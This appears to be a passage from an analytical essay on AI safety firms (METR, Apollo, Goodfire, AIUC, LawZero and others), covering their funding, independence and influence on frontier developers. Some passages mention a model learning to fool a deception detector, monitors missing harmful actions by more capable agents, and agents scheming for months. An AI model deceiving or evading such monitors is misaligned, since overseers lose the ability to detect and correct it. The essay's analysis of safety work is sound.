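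An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a different system. They assigned these factories' auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

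AI audits are harder to check than audits of smokestack emissions, because nobody can learn the true risk by repeating a measurement. A state could assign and pay auditors the way Gujarat's experiment did without solving that problem, but Illinois has not done so.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it still depends on developers for access, and Barnes admitted that it was "not immune from conflicting incentives". She also wrote that METR would accept donations from some AI company employees, though its rules now bar donations from employees of frontier developers. Relying on donors limits how far METR can grow, but the limit is higher than its 2025 budget suggests. Epoch AI, another research non-profit, received $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to its *Support us* page.

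### Interpretability, monitoring, security and insurance

Makers of protective tools can sell to any company that uses AI, so they depend less on a few customers. Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, develops interpretability tools and had raised more than $200 million by early 2026. The Japanese online retailer Rakuten has used Goodfire's methods to detect personal information in messages.

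In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Goodfire's researchers used a model's internal signals to detect claims that were probably false, then rewarded the model for correcting them. The method made Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B model 58% less likely to invent facts. However, a model trained this way might learn to fool the detector, which would make the detector useless for finding real deception.

Anthropic bought a stake in Goodfire in 2025, which is awkward because Goodfire is one of the outside evaluators of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival.

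Monitoring firms watch agents while they work and raise an alarm or block an action when something looks wrong. This is Apollo's new line of business. It usually requires running a second, cheaper model on the first one's output, so the firm needs some inference compute but doesn't need to train a frontier model. The main weakness is that the monitor may not recognise a harmful action by a much more capable agent.

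Security firms try to stop people from stealing models or turning them against others. One such firm, Irregular, wrote an influential paper with RAND on protecting model parameters, according to its *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. Anthropic cited RAND on the same subject when it loosened its safety policy in February 2026. Outside expertise affected what a leading developer thought it could promise, though Anthropic used it to justify promising less.

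The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) hopes to make safety profitable through insurance. It raised $15 million in 2025 and has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Auditors test an agent against the standard, and insurers use the results to set premiums. If an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, the expected claim is $200,000. A safeguard that halves that chance could save the customer up to $100,000 a year in premiums, which is a reason to buy it even if no law requires it. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, announced insurance for its voice agents based on this standard.

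Insurance works best for losses that are common enough to price and small enough to pay. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, and no insurer could compensate for one. AIUC also deals mainly with companies that build products on top of models, so it influences OpenAI or Anthropic only if enough of those companies demand safer models.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern machine learning, thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of system. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. It aims to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own and take no actions.

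Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. The system treats a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, which does not make it true. It also keeps several theories in play instead of committing to the most likely one. If D is the data, the probability of a theory T is

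$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T)$$

so a theory gains credibility when it predicts the data well and was plausible to begin with. To judge whether an action a would cause harm, the system averages over all the theories:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

LawZero wants to use this as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. Suppose one theory has a 90% probability of being correct and implies that an agent's plan carries a 0.1% risk, while another has a 10% probability and implies a 30% risk. The average risk, weighted by those probabilities, is 3.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the plan. A guardrail that used only the more probable theory would allow it.

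A more cautious version would act on the most alarming theory that is still plausible, which here puts the risk at 30%. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved limits on the chance of harm under this approach and tested it on a small artificial problem. The guarantees hold only if the true theory is among those considered. An overly cautious guardrail would also block many harmless plans, and companies would probably switch it off.

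Someone could also turn a system that only makes predictions into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Bengio's group recognises this danger, and preventing it depends as much on how people deploy the system as on the system itself.

LawZero can do its early research by adapting open-weight models, but it will probably need frontier compute eventually. Bengio told the Guardian at the launch that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it controls. He hoped to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. LawZero's launch funding would buy about five hours of OpenAI's planned compute for 2026. Like Safe Superintelligence, LawZero is postponing its largest expense until it has an idea worth scaling up. Unlike Safe Superintelligence, it could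 let another developer or a government train the final system, so it would not have to become a frontier competitor itself.

### The case for more safety companies

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does AI safety research, wants many more people to start businesses in the field. Its essay *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* argues that investors will fund work that donors would not, including expensive experiments that will probably fail. Paying customers also tell a founder quickly whether a product is useful. A team that has built one product is better prepared for the next problem, and successful founders can finance others.

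Customers are an imperfect guide to safety because, as the essay acknowledges, a founder who follows them learns what people believe about a problem, which may differ from the truth. This matters most for rare dangers. A bank can tell whether a monitor catches its coding agent's everyday mistakes, but it has no experience of an agent that schemes for months. AE Studio also has an interest in the argument, since the essay invites readers to do consulting work with the company and to invest in safety companies.

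Critics object that safety products make AI easier to sell. A bank that distrusts AI agents may buy them once it can get monitoring and insurance, and developers can spend the extra revenue on their next models. The best-known precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, published an early version in 2017. OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT, which did more than any other product to start the current race.

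Christiano has since argued that simpler methods would have worked nearly as well, so his research sped up AI only slightly. AE Studio makes a similar argument about startups in general, saying that so many more people work on capability than on safety that anything a safety company adds by accident is negligible. About 70% of the alignment researchers it surveyed rejected the view that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capability. This is weak evidence, because those researchers were judging their own kind of work.

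A rough calculation supports the reply for most products. With frontier compute growing fourfold a year, a safety tool that raised every frontier developer's compute budget by 1% would bring the frontier forward by less than three days. A 10% increase would bring it forward by about 25 days. An ordinary monitoring tool is unlikely to have an effect that large, but a method that opens up a new market might, as human feedback arguably did.

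Wider use can also cancel a tool's direct benefit. If a product halves the rate of accidents but more than doubles the use of AI, the total number of accidents rises. More generally, a cut of s in the accident rate reduces total harm only if use grows by less than

$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A tool that cuts accidents per use by 20% increases total accidents if it raises use by more than 25%. Developers may also respond to better safety research by going faster. In Gan's model of an AI race, this cancelled about a quarter of the research's benefit.

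Another objection is that only careful developers will adopt a safeguard that slows them down, which could let careless ones take the lead. This is a serious concern for lengthy tests and restrictions, but much less so for tools that save their users money. It is also why audit laws matter to premise (4), since they impose the same burden on every large developer.

### Whether revenue changes these firms

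Developers' safety promises weakened partly because frontier compute cost so much. An evaluation firm doesn't have that expense. It needs skilled staff, test environments and access to models, but it can do useful work without multiplying its budget every year to match a rival's. None of the evaluators described here has started training frontier models.

Revenue may still change what these firms work on. Apollo now has to sell monitoring software as well as study scheming, and customers may care more about agents that delete files than about dangers that haven't happened yet. AE Studio plans to begin with consulting that is "mostly-not-alignment-yet" and move towards alignment later, but growth could delay that move. Goodfire is closest to capability work, because a tool that makes models more accurate is valuable to every developer.

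These firms have tried to protect their aims through their governance. Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. The first person to hold the seat is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns. The other two directors can outvote him, though he could resign publicly. Luthien, a smaller safety organisation that is also becoming a public benefit corporation, says it has provided for a similar director but postponed the appointment without setting a date.

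Premise (4) is therefore right about most of the work but overstates the power of the organizations that do it. One year's spending by METR and Apollo, plus all the money raised by Irregular, Goodfire, AIUC and LawZero, would pay for less than three days of OpenAI's planned compute. These organizations can find problems, build defences and develop measures that legislators can require. But they can't decide how a developer trains its next model, and they can't make the developer wait without a law.

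| Kind of firm | Compute needed | Source of income | Influence on frontier models | Chief risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | Low, much of it free from developers | Donations | Warnings and evidence, but no power to stop a release | Developers can withdraw access |
| Commercial evaluators and auditors, such as Apollo and Irregular | Low to moderate | Developers' fees, investors and some donations | Direct advice before release, and compulsory audits in Illinois from 2028 | Reluctance to offend the few paying clients |
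| Interpretability, monitoring and security firms, such as Goodfire | Moderate, mainly for inference and adapting existing models | Customers and investors | Strong if developers adopt their tools | Drift towards making AI more capable or saleable |
| Insurance firms, such as AIUC | Low | Premiums, audits and investors | Indirect, through companies that use the models | Cover for ordinary losses but not catastrophes |
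| Builders of different systems, such as LawZero | Low at first, probably frontier scale later | Donations, perhaps governments later | Potentially large, but unproven | A guardrail weaker than the agents it must control |
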